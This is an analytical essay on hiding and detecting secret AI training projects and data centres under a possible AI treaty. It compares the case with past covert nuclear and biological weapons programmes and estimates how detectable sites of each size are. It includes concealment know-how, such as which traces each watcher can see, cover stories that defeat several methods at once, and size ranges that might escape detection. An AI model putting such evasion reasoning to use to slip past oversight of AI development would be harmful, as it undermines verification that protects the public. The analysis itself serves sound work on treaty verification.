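Intelligence agencies seldom disclose how much they can see of a rival's AI work. The Washington Times gives a second-hand account from Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials. When OpenAI briefed officials before releasing its first reasoning model, it told them it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up, which Mulligan called a jarring moment for OpenAI and the US government.

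OpenAI's estimate of its lead was about right, but it had expected an American company to catch up first, so the surprise was who could do it. If the account is accurate, a government with excellent satellites misjudged a rival that made little effort to hide. This is weak evidence about concealment, because DeepSeek had no treaty to evade and the officials may have known more than they told OpenAI.

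Buildings were easier to track. In June 2025 Strider, a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, published a report giving the addresses, computing capacity, operating status and main backers of 207 AI data centres in China. One was an underwater centre off Hainan which, according to the report, was running assistants based on DeepSeek's models. A government could presumably compile a better list, but nobody can tell from such a list how many sites are missing.

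### When the state is the sponsor

If a government sponsors the secret project, its own regulators no longer threaten it, and the agencies most able to expose a private company's project would protect this one. Officials can classify the permits and instruct the utility. They can also have the police keep visitors away and have counterintelligence officers watch the staff and anyone who approaches them.

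American reporting laws already exempt some government work. New York and Illinois define the "persons" they regulate as companies and other nongovernmental groups, so a government laboratory that trained a model itself would not have to register anything. All three state laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and they let companies remove information from published reports to protect national security. Because of these exemptions, the reports couldn't rule out a secret project, though the exemptions aren't evidence of one.

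A foreign intelligence service would lose many of its easiest sources, such as the permit application and aerial photographs that revealed much about the first Colossus. It could still use foreign suppliers' sales records and the building's heat. The state would also have to tell more officials about the project, including local ones who might otherwise ask why a building needed so much power.

State backing is even more useful for a secret run in a known data centre, because the building already has a believable purpose. Without inspections, a foreign service would depend almost entirely on recruiting staff at the site and intercepting messages.

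### When foreign spies know more than the regulator

A company could also hide a run from its own government while a foreign government knew about it. The regulator reads summaries the company writes, while an engineer recruited by the foreign government can read training logs and internal messages. An engineer secretly working for a foreign company, as prosecutors allege in the Google case, might learn about an unreported run through routine work.

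The foreign government would then have to decide whether to tell anyone. In an open race, it might gain more by quietly copying the work, and a public accusation could expose its source. Under a treaty, it would have a stronger reason to complain. But the accused government might honestly deny the violation because its own regulator did not know about the run.

Such a dispute could be easier to settle than one between two states that are both hiding something. The foreign government could name a building and a date without naming its source, and the home government could use its legal powers to search. This works only if the home government wants to know. Counterintelligence could also reveal the run by accident, since the files a spy had stolen would show what the company had been doing.

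Stricter reporting would reduce the regulator's disadvantage, but an office that held detailed information about every company's unreleased models would be a new target for spies. California and New York both require their offices to limit who can read reports on internal use. A company that wanted to hide a run could use the risk of spying as an excuse not to report it.

The table shows which traces each watcher could still look for. A state-sponsored run in a known data centre leaves the fewest.

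| What someone is hiding | What the home government could find | What a foreign service could find |
|---|---|---|
| A company's secret data centre | Permits, utility and bank records, chip deliveries, staff who talk | Construction, heat, power lines, records of suppliers abroad, recruited staff |
| A company's secret run on rented chips | The cloud provider's records, payments, staff who talk | Recruited staff at either company, intercepted messages |
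| A company's secret run on its own chips | Internal computing records, staff who talk | Recruited staff, intercepted messages |
| A state-sponsored secret data centre | The sponsor already knows; local officials might notice the building | Construction, heat, power lines, records of suppliers abroad, recruited staff |
| A state-sponsored secret run in a known data centre | The sponsor already knows; other agencies would see an ordinary business | Recruited staff, intercepted messages, and chip records if a treaty allows inspections |

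## What past secret state programmes show

States have often tried to hide large technical projects, mostly nuclear weapons programmes. These cases are the best available evidence of how well a government can keep such a project secret when it controls its officials, utilities and press, and its rivals badly want to know what it is doing.

| Project | Hidden from | For roughly how long | What exposed it |
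|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Germany | The whole of Germany's war | Nothing before Germany surrendered |
| Manhattan Project | Soviet Union | Hardly at all | Spies inside the project |
| Soviet biological weapons | Western governments | 15 years | A scientist who defected in 1989 |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Inspectors, Western intelligence | Nine years | Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, then inspectors and defectors |
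| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | Inspectors, the public | Two years | Exiled dissidents in 2002, and possibly American intelligence before them |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | Inspectors, Western intelligence | Six years | Israeli intelligence in 2007 |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | Inspectors, the public | Two to three years | Western intelligence, made public in 2009 |
| Chinese missile silo fields | The public | About a year | A television clip and commercial satellite images in 2021 |

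### Large projects that rivals missed

The Manhattan Project is poor evidence of what a state could hide from a rival with modern surveillance. The project turned farmland at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, into a town of about 75,000 people, and Germany seems to have learned almost nothing useful about it. But Germany had no satellites, no aircraft that could photograph Tennessee and return, and few working spies in the United States.

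Iraq is a better test, because the United States did have satellites when it missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme. From about 1982 Iraq worked to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. The programme cost billions of dollars, and one site, at Tarmiya, was more than three kilometres across. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty. Few analysts were looking for Iraq's main enrichment method, because the United States had used it in the Manhattan Project and then dropped it as inefficient.

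The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected sites in Iraq throughout those years, but only those that Iraq had declared. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that before the war the agency lacked both the political backing and the resources to look for covert sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the same kind of inspection also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria.

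American intelligence also misjudged when the Soviet Union would get its first bomb. Its agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date, and the Manhattan Project's director, Leslie Groves, predicted it would take 20 years, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The Americans had done much better against Germany. According to Jackson's summary of his book in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton thinks this was because one office under Groves ran the whole intelligence effort against Germany.

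Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared how American, British, and West and East German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He found that the larger and more complex the programme, the less accurate their assessments were. This suggests that intelligence agencies often know a large programme exists but misjudge how far it has got.

### How outsiders found out

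Soviet intelligence learned about the Manhattan Project from people working on it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies, mostly motivated by ideology, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and information about enrichment. The project needed scientists too urgently to be selective, and several agencies shared the job of catching spies. The espionage probably sped up the Soviet bomb, though the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without it.

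Ordinary indiscretion was far more common than spying. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), citing the project's declassified official history, reports that investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage. That is one leak for every 86 people employed at the project's peak. At Grimes's low rate, the entire workforce would produce about one exposure in two years. In 1943 several clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. The hundreds of small leaks did not lead to the project's discovery because no German intelligence service was in a position to collect them.

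The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest precedent for hidden use. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its work on them, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Satellites could photograph its institutes but not what was growing in the tanks. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the programme's real scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

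Intelligence agencies also led inspectors to most of the secret nuclear sites. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason it investigated in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers because the country had been defeated in war. The IAEA's routine work did not provide the main lead in any of the four. The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp likewise says, in MIT News' *Explained*, that the most powerful insights into Iran's programme came from traditional intelligence.

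Agencies rarely reveal whether a tip began with a spy, an intercepted message or a photograph, so these tips may not all have come from human sources. American officials later released pictures taken inside the Syrian reactor building, so somebody had either been there or obtained the files of someone who had. Tips could also come late. Western governments told the IAEA about the Syrian site, Al Kibar, only after Israel had bombed it, and the IAEA took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, relayed claims that after Natanz was exposed, it had hundreds of centrifuges ready to enrich uranium and parts for a thousand more.

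Documents can also expose a secret project. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s underground nuclear missile sites mapped in leak* reports that journalists from Danwatch and Der Spiegel analysed more than two million documents. The documents included hundreds of detailed blueprints of rebuilt Russian missile bases, which Danwatch had collected over many months from a public database.

### Seen but not understood

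No insider is known to have helped find the Chinese silos. Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* how a colleague, Hans Kristensen, used a short state-media video of a military exercise to locate a previously unknown training area of 1,000 square kilometres. Builders there had covered new silos with inflatable domes, partly to hide them from satellites. The domes were so distinctive that within a month researchers had used them to find three more fields, with room for 320 silos.

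The silos were news to the public but perhaps not to governments. Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, also in Good Authority, think the American military probably knew about them long before and kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid pressure for a confrontation. They add that China may have wanted outsiders to see the silos. The case therefore shows how cheaply outsiders can now find large, repetitive construction in open desert, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could find construction that a state was doing its best to hide.

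Iran's weapons programme of about 1999 to 2003, called the Amad Plan, left a less reassuring record. In 2018 Israel seized its archive. Albright and Burkhard, in *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure*, list 20 main sites and compare what outsiders had known about each:

| What Western intelligence and the IAEA knew before 2018 | Sites |
|---|---|
| The location and some of the activities | 7 |
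| That the site existed, but not where | 3 |
| Nothing | 9 |
| Unclear, because the archive doesn't describe the site's work | 1 |

Two of the sites that outsiders had missed were tunnel complexes clearly visible in commercial satellite images, but analysts did not know that the tunnels were connected to nuclear weapons. The country had been among the most closely scrutinised in the intervening 15 years.

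### How often states succeed

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) is the best catalogue for studying secret nuclear plants. It covers 241 plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, in 31 countries, between 1939 and 2012. At least 1 plant was built in secret in 21 of those countries. Trying to hide plants is therefore normal for states that want nuclear weapons, but the catalogue can't be used to work out how often they succeed, because it includes only plants that at least two independent sources have confirmed.

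In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, the political scientist Vipin Narang says that 19 countries tried to develop nuclear weapons and ten succeeded. Among those that relied on secrecy without a powerful protector, South Africa is the only success. It built its weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them, and disclosed the programme in 1993, largely to the world's surprise. The United States had suspected a programme but had poor coverage of the Southern Hemisphere. Iraq, Libya and Syria all got caught, though Narang thinks Syria was within weeks of finishing its reactor. One success among these four named cases is a 25% success rate, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%.

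Intelligence estimates offer larger samples. Bollfrass found that American and British estimates of foreign nuclear programmes were right well over 90% of the time, while those of the continental European services he studied were right about half the time. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines almost 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to build the bomb. Close to 80% of the testable assessments were correct.

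These percentages include correct "no" answers, so they are not detection rates. If five countries in a hundred had secret programmes, an analyst who always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time and find none of them. The direction of the errors is more informative. According to Bollfrass, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Iraq in 2003, when the United States went to war over weapons that didn't exist, was a major exception.

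Miller also found that the American assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, and credits the improvement to learning from early failures. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a similar pattern in inspections and monitoring, which have mostly improved in bursts after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors much wider access in the states that accept it. Baker finds no known major failure under the new rules, but they have hardly been tested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons while the rules applied to it. Anyone watching for secret AI projects would be near the start of this learning process.

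### The cases nobody knows about

A programme that stayed secret for good would appear in none of these studies. If every secret programme had the same chance of eventually coming to light, then:

true number of programmes = number discovered ÷ chance of discovery

If countries that built secret plants had a 90% chance of being discovered, the 21 known cases would imply about two undiscovered ones. If the chance were 50%, there would be about 21 more. The second figure is hard to believe. Fuhrmann and Tkach checked all 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and for each of the 38 not known to have pursued such plants, they found at least five sources indicating that it never had. Few states, then, have probably kept an entire enrichment or plutonium programme secret for decades.

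That reasoning doesn't apply to individual sites within a programme that everyone already suspects. The Iranian archive and the inspections of defeated Iraq are unusually valuable because they gave outsiders a nearly complete list of sites, including those they had missed. Outsiders had located seven of Iran's 20 main sites, and American planners had targeted fewer than a tenth of Iraq's, even though both governments were under suspicion. Similarly, a rival might know that a state had a secret AI project but not where most of its chips were.

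Estimates of a known programme's size can also remain imprecise. North Korea has a known enrichment plant at Yongbyon and possibly others. Figures reported by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, put the country's stock of highly enriched uranium at between 300 and 1,700 kilograms at the start of 2024.

### How far the comparison holds

A large AI data centre should be much easier to find than a modern enrichment plant. Iran built Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, which would draw well under a megawatt and, by Iran Watch's calculation, need only about 3,000 square metres. A hall of that area could hold roughly 15 MW of AI equipment if the operator could remove the heat. The 100,000 H100s that could repeat Grok 4's training need about 200 MW, so analysts who missed Fordow-sized sites might still find a data centre that large.

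Satellite images have also improved since most of these cases. Korda writes that the best affordable commercial images in 2010 had a resolution close to one metre. Several companies now offer 25 centimetres or better, and some can photograph the whole globe daily at 50 centimetres. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and comparing two radar images can show that vehicles have disturbed a dirt road.

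A covert AI project would also need new supplies more often. A working enrichment plant can make the same material for decades, but an AI project has to keep replacing its chips to stay near the frontier. Baker adds that uranium and the equipment to process it come from many more places than advanced chips do. But the nuclear record is a reason not to rely too heavily on imports to expose a project. Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies were typically less accurate about programmes that imported heavily. American and British intelligence were watching the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan when he began importing parts, and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

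Computing leaves behind no equivalent of radioactive material. Inspectors took samples at three suspected Iranian sites and found particles of processed uranium, which Iran struggled to explain. An empty hall that once held AI chips would contain no comparable evidence. Nuclear tests also produce shock waves and radioactive particles, which a network of about 300 stations can detect, but testing an AI model produces neither. This difference matters less when inspectors are searching for a nuclear plant that is still operating. Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting such plants from traces in the environment, partly because simple countermeasures can defeat this kind of detection.

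An undeclared nuclear plant is suspicious in itself, since states seldom have a peaceful reason to hide one. Finding an unlisted data centre would prove very little unless a treaty required states to declare data centres.

Hidden AI training is also harder to detect at declared sites than diverted nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors are good at checking declared sites because they can weigh the uranium and plutonium. Baker finds no case of a state even trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under full safeguards. States that cheated built secret sites instead. Computing time can't be weighed, and until inspectors have a reliable way to account for it, a state with a large declared fleet of chips has less reason to build a secret AI equivalent of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant.

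The most worrying difference is that training an AI model takes much less time than developing a nuclear bomb. Baker notes that states under nuclear inspection built secret facilities several times, but each weapons programme came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. Late discovery was good enough because making a bomb took so long. Iraq hid its enrichment work for about nine years and still didn't have one. A state that hid an AI site for as long as Syria hid Al Kibar could spend two years building it and still have time for more than a dozen three-month training runs.

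## At what size concealment becomes implausible

A gigawatt data centre would be very hard to hide, but governments would have great difficulty finding one that drew as little power as Iran's Fordow plant. Koopmanschap and Barten look for the size at which detection starts to fail.

They divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. In the other two jobs, inspectors start with chips they already know about.

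### The methods at five sizes

The first four rows of the table follow Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, using their rough figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The last row is based on evidence about the largest known sites. Costs are based on the manufacturer's price for recent servers.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What satellites see | Customers with similar loads | Server cost | If nobody hides it | If a state hides it |
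|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary cooling | Millions of mid-size businesses | $1.8 million | Very hard to find | Very hard to find |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | Hotels, cold stores, supermarkets | $18 million | Hard to find | Very hard to find |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Far more cooling than so small a building needs | Factories, campuses, other data centres | $180 million | Mostly detectable | Might stay hidden |
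| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large cooling plant and a substation | Chip factories, cryptocurrency mines | $1.8 billion | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | One of the largest sites of its kind | The largest smelters | $18 billion | Very hard to miss | Implausible at one site |

Small sites are hard to find because their cooling equipment is common. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings have the kind of air-conditioning unit that could cool 100 H100-equivalents. Only 3% have central chillers, which could cool 1,000, but those buildings contain 19% of commercial floor space, so a search for chillers would pick out many large buildings. Even a complete list of data centres would be long, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW.

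Other methods do little to fill this gap. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but still only of the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little because the chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data inside the building. Instruments that detect vibrations from fans and compressors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but aren't practical for searching a country.

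Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They caution that the lower figure rests on one open analysis, Joshua Clymer's classifier of satellite images, which doesn't establish that smaller sites are undetectable. The upper figure is a judgement, because hardly anyone has studied deliberate concealment.

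Scher and Thiergart reach a similar view for different reasons. They think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 MW each. They expect a state could fairly easily disguise any difference in cooling between AI chips and ordinary servers. Ordinary data centres would also provide plenty of cover, since more than 80% of the power data centres used in 2024 went to non-AI work.

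Nobody has published a comparable study of hiding a million H100-equivalents at one site. Only two known sites are that large, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, and their owners weren't hiding them. But Epoch AI's small team has used public sources to map sites below 50 MW, a twentieth of the power a million H100-equivalents would need. For a site that large to stay hidden, a rival government with its own satellites and spies would have to miss the site's heat and its power use, each roughly equal to the output of a large power station, for as long as it ran.

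Hiding a single site from a capable rival probably becomes implausible somewhere above 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the published evidence can't place the limit more exactly. A million chips could more plausibly be hidden if they were spread across many sites. The AI Futures Project's median estimate, as quoted by a reader of its *Plan A*, is that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents before a deal, not counting the chance of later discovery. That estimate doesn't cover whether they could all run in one building.

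### What each size could train in a year

At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, one H100 running for a year performs:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10²² FLOP

Multiplying this by the number of H100-equivalents gives the largest run each site could complete in a year.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Share of Grok 4's total | Comparison | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
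|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.25% | A third of DeepSeek-R1 | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5% | Just over half of GPT-4 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 25% | Six times GPT-4 | 9 to 10 months |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 250% | 59 times GPT-4 | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 2,500% | 590 times GPT-4 | 3 days |

In December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 20 months to do one.

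How these totals compare with the frontier in late 2026 depends on which model counts as the frontier. Grok 4's training run is the largest on public record, but some newer models may have used more compute. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that two recent models, Mythos and Spud, were plausibly the first large enough to make full use of 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could supply that much compute in about nine and a half months, while one with 10,000 would need nearly eight years.

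However, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform that much computation within a year, though its operators would also need methods as good as Anthropic's to match those models' abilities.

The table is also based on every chip working on a single run all year. If a project with 10,000 H100-equivalents used two-thirds of its computing for experiments, its final run would reach about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twice GPT-4's total. The run could last longer than a year, and Epoch AI finds that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run that lasted several years would probably produce an outdated model, unless a treaty had stopped everyone else from advancing.

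A site too small to train a frontier model could still help a state cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a state that does forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then uses the results in a large training run at a declared data centre. Inspectors who reviewed the declared run might notice an undisclosed method, which could reveal the secret research even if they never found the cluster.

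### When several methods search for the same site

Weak methods can be fairly effective together. Suppose that satellites have a 50% chance of missing a certain site, power records 60%, and chip sales records 70%. If the three methods fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

Investigators would then have a 79% chance of finding the site, although none of the methods has a better than even chance alone.

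This calculation fails if one cover story can fool all three methods. Suppose the state says that the site is an ordinary commercial data centre. That would explain the cooling equipment, the electricity and the chip purchases. If there is a 40% chance that investigators believe the story, all three methods fail together in those cases. To keep the same overall miss rates, the methods must do better whenever investigators don't believe the story, with miss rates of about 17%, 33% and 50%. The chance that all three miss the site is now:

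0.4 + 0.6 × (0.17 × 0.33 × 0.5) ≈ 0.42

The risk of missing the site has doubled, although each method is as reliable as before. An analyst who looked only at each method's own record would not notice the increase.

Satellite images and power records can each expose a site that the other misses, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as independent. But analysts use both to judge whether a building fits its stated purpose, so the same plausible cover story can defeat both. A technician who has seen the chips, or a count showing that chips are not where they should be, is more likely to reveal the deception. Adding a source of this kind may help more than adding another type of image.

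If a state divides its chips among several sites, the chance that all of them stay hidden depends on how closely their risks of discovery are linked. If each of 20 sites had a 90% chance of staying hidden, and those chances were independent, all 20 would stay hidden only 12% of the time. But if they all used the same cover story and investigators believed it, all 20 might stay hidden. If investigators saw through it at one site, they would know what to look for at the others.

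### False alarms

Investigators also have to deal with innocent buildings that look suspicious. Suppose they check 20,000 industrial buildings, two of which secretly contain data centres. Their method recognises 90% of hidden data centres and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings. On average, it would produce:

real finds = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

false alarms = 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200

Fewer than one suspect in a hundred would be a real data centre, even though the method is right about 99% of the time.

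An error rate of 1% may be optimistic. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which maps solar farms and wind turbines around the world from satellite images, reports that removing false positives from such searches takes a lot of work. This work is needed even though these sites look distinctive and their owners don't usually disguise them.

Using more methods doesn't automatically help. If investigators follow up every building that any of three methods flags, and each method wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, they will get about 600 false alarms. If they follow up only buildings that two methods flag, the list becomes much shorter, but they miss more real sites. For example, if a second, independent method recognises 80% of hidden data centres and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary buildings, requiring both methods to agree would cut the first method's false alarms from 200 to 20, but would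 also reduce the chance of catching each hidden site from 90% to 72%.

Suspicions about a hidden data centre eventually have to be checked in person. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on inspections for this, because a large data centre is obvious from inside. It suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has been converted into a secret data centre.

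That is practical for smelters because there are few. If a treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, the number American and Russian nuclear inspectors had, visiting all 200 suspects would take about 11 years. Visiting the 21 or so that remained after the second check would take 14 months. An informant who named the right town might reduce the list to a few buildings.

False alarms become a much bigger problem as the hidden site gets smaller. The United States has millions of businesses that could use as much electricity as 100 H100-equivalents. A method that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce tens of thousands of false alarms.

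### Whether discovery comes in time

Finding a secret site helps only if it happens before the project achieves its aim. Suppose a state wants to repeat Grok 4's training run with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about five months. Suppose also that rivals have a 3% chance of finding the site in any month, or about 31% in a year.

| Situation | Months it must stay hidden | Chance of discovery in time |
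|---|---|---|
| New site, built at Stargate Abilene's pace | 29 | 59% |
| New site, built at the first Colossus's pace | 9 | 24% |
| Site completed before anyone starts looking | 5 | 14% |

The 3% is only an illustration, and the real chance would vary from month to month. It would probably be higher during construction, when satellites can see foundations and deliveries, so the last row may be too optimistic. Teague and colleagues identify this problem for underwater sites. If a state laid the power cables before a treaty took effect, monitors would have no suspicious installation to observe, although repair ships might still reveal the site later.

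Even the relatively fast discovery of the nuclear site at Natanz took about two years. By then, an AI project that built at Abilene's pace would be about to start training.

A smaller site is harder to notice but has to stay hidden for longer. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, Grok 4's training run would take about four years instead of five months. At the same 3% monthly risk of discovery, the chance of being discovered during the run alone would be about 77%. To match the five-month run's overall risk, the smaller site would have to cut its monthly risk to about 0.3%. A 10 MW site might achieve that, but its size alone doesn't guarantee it.

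*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets deadlines meant to bring existing chips under monitoring before they could reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents would be monitored within 10 days, and every cluster above 100 within 100 days. Running at peak speed, clusters of those sizes would need about 12 and 117 days to reach the limit. At 40% utilisation they would need two and a half times as long, which gives inspectors more time.

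The schedule gives inspectors until the end of the first day to register clusters of more than 10,000 chips, but 100,000 H100s running at peak speed could pass the limit in under three hours. The proposal therefore calls for governments to locate the largest clusters before the treaty takes effect. The schedule also depends on owners declaring their chips or investigators tracing them, so it can't set a deadline for finding a site that a government is hiding.

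Inspectors with access to a known site could detect hidden training much faster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a power meter there could detect most hidden training runs within a day.

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, but other governments would still need time to act. If confirming a suspicion took six months, investigators would have to find the site at least six months before the run ended. For a five-month run, they would have to find it at least a month before training started.

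Governments may have much more time to detect a project that aims to overtake other developers than one that aims only to complete a single large run. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenth as much computing would slow AI-driven research about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 17 times as many as a hidden site with 100,000. If the same relationship held across that gap, the hidden project would take about nine years to make the progress OpenAI could make in one, with a range of roughly five to thirteen.
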